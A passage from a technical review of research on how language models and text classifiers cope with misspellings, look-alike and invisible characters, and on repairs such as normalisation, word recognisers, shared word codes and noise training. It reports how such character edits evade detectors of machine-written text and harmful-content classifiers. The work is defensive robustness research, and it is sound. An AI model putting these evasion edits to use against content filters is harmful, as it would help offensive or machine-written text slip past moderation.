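To locate the repair inside a model, Garg and Beck ran a corrupted text through it and replaced some of its vectors with those from the clean text, one layer at a time. They measured how much each replacement changed the score for the correct answer. A large change from replacing the vectors at the altered words means the outcome still depends on those positions, while a very small one means the model has probably already moved the information from those words elsewhere.

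In the first layer of the number model, a clean vector at an altered position had about 20 times the effect of one at an intact position. By the fourth or fifth layer, clean vectors at intact positions had the larger effect, and in the final layers almost all of the effect came from the position where the model predicts the next number. The five language models showed the same shift from altered to intact positions, at a depth that varied with the task. The researchers could test this only for replaced words and shuffled letters, because the clean and corrupted texts must have the same number of tokens.

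This fits Yang and colleagues' finding that removing recovered words from a model's vectors does harm in early layers but has little effect in late ones. Other words take up information from the altered word early on, whether that information reflects a successful repair or lasting damage. The shift doesn't show that the model identified the word, though. Information also has to move from the words to the answer position in clean text, so some of the pattern may just be how these models normally produce an answer.

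Garg and Beck then tested whether a model's early vectors can predict failure. They took the first layer's output vector at the end of the prompt and trained a weighted sum of its numbers to predict whether the answer would be wrong. The average AUROC was 0.78. Flagging the riskiest 10% of texts caught 16% to 33% of the failures, depending on the model, compared with 10% for random flagging.

The early vector could predict failure for reasons that have little to do with word recovery. The score combines texts with different amounts of corruption, and heavily corrupted texts fail more often, so part of the 0.78 may reflect how damaged the text is. Some questions are also harder than others even when clean. The prediction could still be useful for choosing which texts to check, but it doesn't show that the first layer determines whether the repair succeeds.

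### When context misleads

Context can also lead a model to the wrong word. In *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, Lee, Ak and colleagues (2026) studied this in vision-language models, which take images as well as text. They altered one word on each of 500 English pages, highlighted it in yellow and asked the model Qwen3-VL-4B to read it. Most of the answers not in the table were close to the altered word.

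| Highlighted word | Copied exactly | Changed back to the original | Unrelated word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 96.4% | – | 2.8% |
| Letters shuffled | 69.2% | 4.9% | 3.9% |
| Look-alike letters | 62.8% | 6.0% | 3.8% |
| Random letters | 76.2% | 0.0% | 4.0% |

The model never restored the original word when random letters had replaced all of it. The surrounding text was the same as in the other versions, so that text wasn't enough without some of the word's own letters. However, the prompt asked the model to read the word, not to guess what the writer had meant.

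In most cases in the last column, the model answered with a prominent word from elsewhere on the page. It read an altered "Leonardo" as "innovation" in an article about disruptive innovation, and an altered "coverage" as "robocalls" in a news story about robocalls. In these examples, it gave the same wrong answer for all three alterations. Lee and colleagues call this *context leakage* and suggest that the model falls back on the page's most prominent word when it can't read the highlighted one.

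The model also gave an unrelated answer for 2.8% of the unaltered words, so the alterations added only about one such error per hundred words. In some cases it may have read the wrong part of the page. The examples still show why a sensible-looking word doesn't prove that the model recovered the original. If a classifier's repair step made the same mistake, replacing "Leonardo" with "innovation" would probably leave the article's topic clear, but replacing an insult with a topic word would remove the evidence that the message was offensive.

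Altered words can also cause errors in the intact words around them. In a separate test, Lee and colleagues asked 15 systems to copy whole pages. When about 7% of the words had shuffled letters, Qwen3-VL-4B's error rate on the intact words rose from 0.40% to 2.93%. For Tesseract, a traditional text-recognition program, it rose only from 0.40% to 0.57%. Lee and colleagues think this is because vision-language models rely more on predicting likely text. The models that most often changed altered words back to the originals also tended to make more errors elsewhere.

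Even when every word is readable, unrelated harmless text can dilute the evidence for a label.

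## What repairs restore and what that shows about the cause

If invisible characters cause a classifier to mislabel a text, removing them should bring back the correct label. Repairs can therefore test explanations of why a score fell. One way to compare them is by the share of the loss they recover:

share recovered = (repaired score − altered score) / (clean score − altered score)

If edits lower F1 from 0.90 to 0.60 and a repair raises it to 0.81, the repair recovers 0.21 of the 0.30 lost, or 70%. That figure doesn't count any harm the repair does to clean text. Even a successful repair can leave the cause unclear, because restoring a word's spelling also restores its tokens.

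### Cleaning the characters

Shill and Nandi cleaned their altered texts, then reran the nine detectors of machine-written text. To clean the texts, they deleted zero-width characters, replaced look-alike letters using a list of 47 pairs, and applied NFKC, the stronger form of normalisation. They kept the thresholds that flagged 1% of unaltered human texts. The table shows how many machine texts the detectors caught after cleaning, as a percentage of the number they caught before the texts were altered.

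| Edit | Texts restored exactly | Detection after cleaning |
|---|---|---|
| Invisible characters | 97% | 100% for all nine detectors |
| Look-alike letters | 31% | 86% to 104% |
| Extra spaces | 0% | 0% to 92% |

When they also reduced each run of spaces to a single space, detection in the last row rose to between 90% and 100%. Cleaning also reduced false alarms, and the detector that had flagged 98% of human texts containing invisible characters went back to flagging 1%.

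This result was almost guaranteed for invisible characters, because cleaning made nearly all the texts identical to the originals, so the detectors received the same tokens and gave the same scores. This confirms that the inserted characters caused the whole loss. It can't show how much of the loss came from unfamiliar characters and how much from fragmented words, because cleaning removes both.

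The repair restored few texts with look-alike letters exactly, mainly because the repair table lacked a Cyrillic letter that resembles a capital I. Most detectors still returned close to their original performance, so a few leftover characters seem to do limited harm.

A longer table didn't work better. Unicode's list of 1,861 pairs reversed 99.9% of the substituted letters, compared with 99.3% for the short table. But it changed 15% of the clean texts, compared with 3%, and raised false alarms on clean human text for four of the nine detectors, while the short table raised them for none. One problem is that the long list turns a look-alike capital I into a lower-case l, which creates a new misspelling.

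Cleaning can't repair a typo made of ordinary letters, because each character is already in its standard form. It also can't undo word substitutions. In a second collection, where the look-alike edits also replaced some whole words, cleaning brought detection back to between 16% and 91% of its original level.

### Correcting the spelling

Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019) tried to repair ordinary typos by placing a word recogniser in front of BERT in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*. They first searched each film-review sentence for a single-character edit that would change BERT's label, by swapping, deleting, inserting or replacing letters inside words of at least four letters. One such edit lowered BERT's accuracy from 90.3% to 45.8%, and two lowered it to 24.6%. People read a sample of 50 altered reviews that BERT got wrong and found that 48 still expressed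 the original opinion.

The recogniser is a small neural network that receives each word's first letter, its last letter, and how often each letter appears in between, but not the order of those letters. "Beautiful" and "beuatiful" therefore give it the same input. It uses this input and the surrounding words to choose a word from a list of 10,000. Pruthi and colleagues trained it on film reviews with the same four kinds of typo as in the test.

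When the recogniser can't match a word to its list, the system must give BERT something else. The researchers tried keeping the word as typed, replacing it with the neutral word "a", and passing it to a second recogniser with about 78,000 words. They compared these options with an ordinary spelling corrector and with extra training on altered text. The first column of figures gives the share of words still wrong after correction when every longer word had a typo.

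| System | Words still wrong | Accuracy, clean text | After one chosen edit | After two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT alone | – | 90.3% | 45.8% | 24.6% |
| BERT trained on random edits | – | 90.2% | 41.0% | 15.8% |
| BERT trained on edits that had fooled it | – | 89.6% | 47.0% | 20.2% |
| Spelling corrector | 11.2% | 89.0% | 67.0% | 55.0% |
| Recogniser, unknown words kept | 10.2% | 89.8% | 68.0% | 58.5% |
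| Recogniser, second recogniser for unknown words | 6.9% | 89.3% | 73.0% | 67.5% |
| Recogniser, unknown words replaced by "a" | 10.6% | 88.3% | 75.0% | 68.0% |

The best version recovered about two thirds of the accuracy lost to one edit and lowered accuracy on clean text by 2 points. It scored 88.3% with zero, one or two swaps, because swapping inner letters doesn't change the recogniser's input. Deletions and insertions do change it, and accuracy fell to 81.1% after a deletion and 78.0% after an insertion.

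Surprisingly, the version that corrected the most words wasn't the most robust. Pruthi and colleagues explain this with a quantity they call *sensitivity*:

sensitivity = different results after correction / misspelled versions tried

A recogniser that turns 100 misspellings of a word into 11 different results has a sensitivity of 11%. Sensitivity was about 11% for the version that used "a", 15% for the one with a second recogniser, and 30% for the one that kept unknown words. A search succeeds if it finds one result that misleads BERT, so a repair that produces fewer different results gives it fewer chances, even if more of those results are the wrong word. Correcting more words might matter more against random typos.

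After one edit, BERT's accuracy was 7 points higher when "a" replaced the unknown words than when BERT received them as typed. Since "a" gives no information about whether a film is good, some misspelled words must have pushed BERT towards the wrong label, rather than merely failing to support the right one.

Replacing unknown words can reduce accuracy when names matter. On 200 examples of a task that involves judging whether two sentences mean the same thing, it lowered accuracy on clean text from 89.0% to 84.0%, because some correctly spelled names weren't in the recogniser's vocabulary. Keeping unknown words didn't reduce accuracy on clean text and still raised accuracy after one edit from 60.0% to 84.5%.

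*Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* (Chai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a newer approach, in which a language model rewrites a message several times. The classifier labels the original and all the rewrites, and the system averages the probabilities, so one bad version has less influence. This can work only if the language model can still recover the message's meaning. When Zhuo and colleagues told a model to rewrite maths problems full of typos, it solved no more of them than before.

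### One code for a word and its typos

Jones and colleagues tested Pruthi and colleagues' recogniser on much heavier edits, with a typo allowed in every word. BERT's average accuracy over six tasks was 35.3% with the recogniser and 6.6% without it, so the recogniser restored only about 36% of the accuracy lost to the typos. It relies partly on neighbouring words, which could now have typos too, and the search for damaging typos had far more combinations to choose from.

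Jones and colleagues therefore developed a method that groups words that share possible typos and gives each group a single code, without trying to find the intended word. "At" and "aunt", for example, can both become "aut". A typo can change the code that BERT receives if the two words have different codes. Giving them the same code prevents this, but BERT then can't tell the words apart even when they are spelled correctly.

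The method balances these two problems by giving each possible grouping a value:

value = 0.7 × stability + 0.3 × fidelity

*Stability* is higher when a word's typos lead to fewer codes, and *fidelity* is higher when frequent words don't share a code. A program starts with 100,000 words in separate groups and keeps merging the two groups whose merger raises the value most, until no merger raises it. Each group's code is its most frequent word, so BERT still receives ordinary words. A typo that could come from several words gets the code of the most frequent one.

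Jones and colleagues trained BERT on text converted to these codes. A sentence can have an enormous number of misspelled versions, but they usually produce only a few sequences of codes. For 66% of film-review sentences, every allowed combination of typos produced the same sequence. The researchers could therefore check all the sequences and calculate the true worst-case accuracy. For the other systems, they could only search for harmful typos, so the true worst-case accuracy may be lower than they measured.

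| System | Average accuracy, clean text | Typos allowed in every word |
|---|---|---|
| BERT alone | 86.2% | 6.6% |
| BERT trained on random typos | 83.1% | 12.2% |
| BERT with the word recogniser | 78.2% | 35.3% |
| BERT with group codes | 76.1% | 71.3% |

The codes recovered about 81% of the loss without using any context. One typo per word must therefore leave enough letters to narrow most words down to a small group, and the group is often enough to predict the right label. Much of BERT's loss came from how much each misspelling changed its input.

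The repair lowered accuracy on clean text by 10 points, though the loss varied by task. It was 6 points for judging whether two questions mean the same thing and 15 for judging whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI).

### Training on altered text

In both studies, adding random typos to the training text gave little protection against a search for harmful edits, which can target whatever weaknesses remain after training. Pruthi and colleagues also found that what BERT had learned didn't generalize to misspellings of new words.

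Training helped much more in the second half of Huertas-García and colleagues' experiments, where the test edits were not chosen to fool a particular model. They altered 10% to 100% of the training messages, mixing all three levels of difficulty. They either made the alterations once, before training, or kept making new ones throughout training.

BERT's average loss of macro-F1 on COVID-19 posts fell from 12% to between 2% and 4%, depending on the mix. On offensive tweets, the loss fell much less, from 8% to between 5% and 8%. The table shows BERT's macro-F1 when the researchers altered the training messages once. The scores after the harshest edits (65% of words at level 3) are calculated from the rounded losses in the paper.

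| Training messages altered | COVID posts, clean | COVID posts, harshest edits | Tweets, clean | Tweets, harshest edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.968 | 0.76 | 0.778 | 0.67 |
| 10% | 0.965 | 0.91 | 0.787 | 0.68 |
| 50% | 0.960 | 0.92 | 0.789 | 0.70 |
| 75% | 0.952 | 0.91 | 0.796 | 0.72 |
| 100% | 0.944 | 0.92 | 0.419 | – |

On the COVID posts, altering one in ten training messages recovered about 70% of the F1 lost to the harshest edits and hardly changed the score on unedited text. On the tweets, the best mix recovered only about half. Perhaps a tweet's label more often depends on one or two offensive words, so the model has less evidence to learn from in the rest of the text.

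BERT's tokeniser stayed the same, so it still broke the altered words into fragments. Most of the loss on COVID posts therefore came from a lack of training on such text. Fragmentation may have made that training necessary, but it didn't prevent BERT from finding the right label once trained.

However, BERT may have learned to rely on other evidence in the message instead of recognising the altered words. *When Is Noise Response Universal?* (2026) supports this possibility. At the same noise level, character edits changed the sequence of tokens 6 to 10 times as much as word edits did. Training on character noise reduced the shift that character edits caused in a model's output, from 0.30 to 0.17 on one measure. Training on word noise reduced it by the same amount, although that noise presumably contained no misspellings to learn from.

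Some of the benefit was specific to the edits used in training. Huertas-García and colleagues tested BERT on COVID posts altered by AugLy, whose edits it hadn't been trained on. The extra training lowered BERT's loss on these posts from 9% to between 4% and 8%. One version of mBART, trained with half of the tweets altered, became more fragile, and its loss on AugLy's edits rose from 7% to 15%.

Here too, a classifier can lose little F1 when text is altered and still be poor. After training only on altered COVID posts, Pythia lost at most 2% of its macro-F1 to the edits, but its macro-F1 on unaltered posts had dropped from 0.938 to 0.794. On the harshest edits it scored about 0.78, no better than the 0.79 it scored without this training.

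The score of 0.419 in the table is one of the two complete failures mentioned earlier. BERT did not fail when the researchers kept making new alterations to the tweets during training, and it scored 0.753 on clean text. Training only on altered text worked for BERT on COVID posts with or without new alterations during training, so the failure on tweets may partly have been an unlucky training run.

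### Varying the splits in training

Altering training messages changes both their letters and their tokens. A cleaner test of fragmentation would train a classifier on correctly spelled text that the tokeniser splits in different ways. Kudo's method produces such splits at random for the unigram model. *BPE-dropout*, which Provilkov and colleagues introduced in 2020, produces them for byte-pair encoding by randomly skipping some merges during training.

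With the invented token list, "weathering" normally becomes "weather" and "ing". If the tokeniser skips the merge that builds "weather", the word becomes "wea", "ther" and "ing". A model that often receives both versions can learn that they mean the same thing. Byte-pair encoding splits the misspelling "waethering" into "wa", "e", "ther" and "ing". Learning from both versions could help the model with this misspelling, because it would already have learned from "ther" and "ing" as parts of "weathering".

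If a classifier trained this way lost much less F1 from typos than an otherwise identical one with fixed splits, that would be good evidence that unfamiliar fragments cause part of the loss, because it wouldn't have learned this robustness from misspelled words. Altıntaş and colleagues recommend investigating both methods for this kind of robustness, but they didn't test either.

### Models without word pieces

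Researchers can also avoid fragmentation by building models that don't use word pieces. Two early examples from Google are CANINE, which takes in single characters, and ByT5, which takes in bytes.

HotFlip showed that avoiding word pieces doesn't protect a model against edits chosen to fool it. Pruthi and colleagues also tested two older networks without a word recogniser, one that took in characters and one that took in whole words. One edit lowered the character network's accuracy from 70.3% to 32.6%, but the word network's only from 79.2% to 58.6%. The word network turns most misspellings into the same unknown token, so the search has few different inputs to try, whereas each misspelling gives the character network a new input. The word network's low sensitivity helped here too, even though the unknown token contains no information about the word.

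Reading text as bytes helped in some cases against errors that were not chosen for their effect on the model. Altıntaş and colleagues' byte-level model had a clear advantage on English spelling and grammar mistakes but hardly any on English noise. In the other four languages, noise lowered its accuracy by 18%, compared with an average of 21%. It also needed more tokens per word than any other model in all five languages.

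Processing text as an image removes word pieces too, and preserves the resemblance between similar characters. *Enhancing Robustness of Autoregressive Language Models against Orthographic Attacks via Pixel-based Approach* (2025) compared such a model with an ordinary language model on film-review sentences in which random characters had been replaced by others from a fixed list. Accuracy dropped by 0.3 for the image-based model and 0.6 for the ordinary one. The image-based model's loss was still large, so broken tokens can't be the only problem.

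### Separating the causes

Styled characters, such as circled letters, show the effect of unfamiliar characters most clearly. They lowered accuracy by an average of 53% across Altıntaş and colleagues' fourteen models. The byte-level model also lost 53%, so doing without word pieces didn't help. The model whose tokeniser applies NFKC, which converts styled characters to ordinary ones, avoided most of the loss, and its accuracy fell by only 11%.

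Fragmentation is harder to separate from a lack of training, because a model can learn to use fragments. *Distilling Token-Trained Models into Byte-Level Models* (2026) tested whether training is always enough by converting a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to bytes, then training both versions on altered examples of HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible ending for a short text. With spaces between all the characters, the original model's score stayed at 46.59 after ten passes through the training examples, while the byte-level model's score rose from 48.78 to 56.07.

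All the letters still reached the original model, so missing information can't explain its lack of progress. The paper attributes this to the fixed list of tokens. The result is the strongest evidence here that some losses come from how a model receives text and that training on altered text doesn't always remove them. However, converting the model to bytes involved extra training, so the two versions differed in more than their input. For the edits to COVID posts, by contrast, training removed most of the loss with the tokeniser unchanged.

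Another part of the loss comes from missing information. Jones and colleagues also applied their codes to words with shuffled inner letters. A search for harmful shuffles lowered BERT's average accuracy from 86.2% to 15.7%, but with codes designed for shuffles, BERT was guaranteed to label 81.4% correctly. When they used the same grouping method for typos, the guarantee was 70.0%. (This was a simpler method than the one in the table, and puts all words linked by shared typos in one group.)

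BERT received ordinary, unfragmented words in both tests, so fragmentation can't explain the 11-point gap. The gap more likely arises because a shuffled word keeps all its letters and rarely matches more than one word, while a word with a missing or wrong letter often matches several. Context, which the codes ignore, could settle some of these ambiguous cases and recover part of the gap.

When whole words are missing, even a method trained to repair the damage recovers much less. In *CDAE* (2026), Heydari, Abbasi and colleagues trained a small network to make BERT's vector for an altered sentence resemble the original's vector. They tested how often the original sentence was the closest match.

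| Share of content words altered | Replaced by synonyms | Replaced by a blank marker | Deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.8% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| 50% | 98.3% | 96.8% | 87.7% |
| 90% | 90.8% | 65.9% | 47.1% |

The network nearly always found the right sentence when few words were missing, because the remaining words identified it. When 90% of the words were changed, it did much better if they were replaced with synonyms, which preserve some of the meaning, than if they were deleted. The experiment didn't include misspellings or classification, but a classifier is also limited by the information left in the text. If an edit makes the only insult in a message unrecognisable, and the other words would fit a harmless message equally well, no repair to the tokeniser or the training can reliably restore the correct label.
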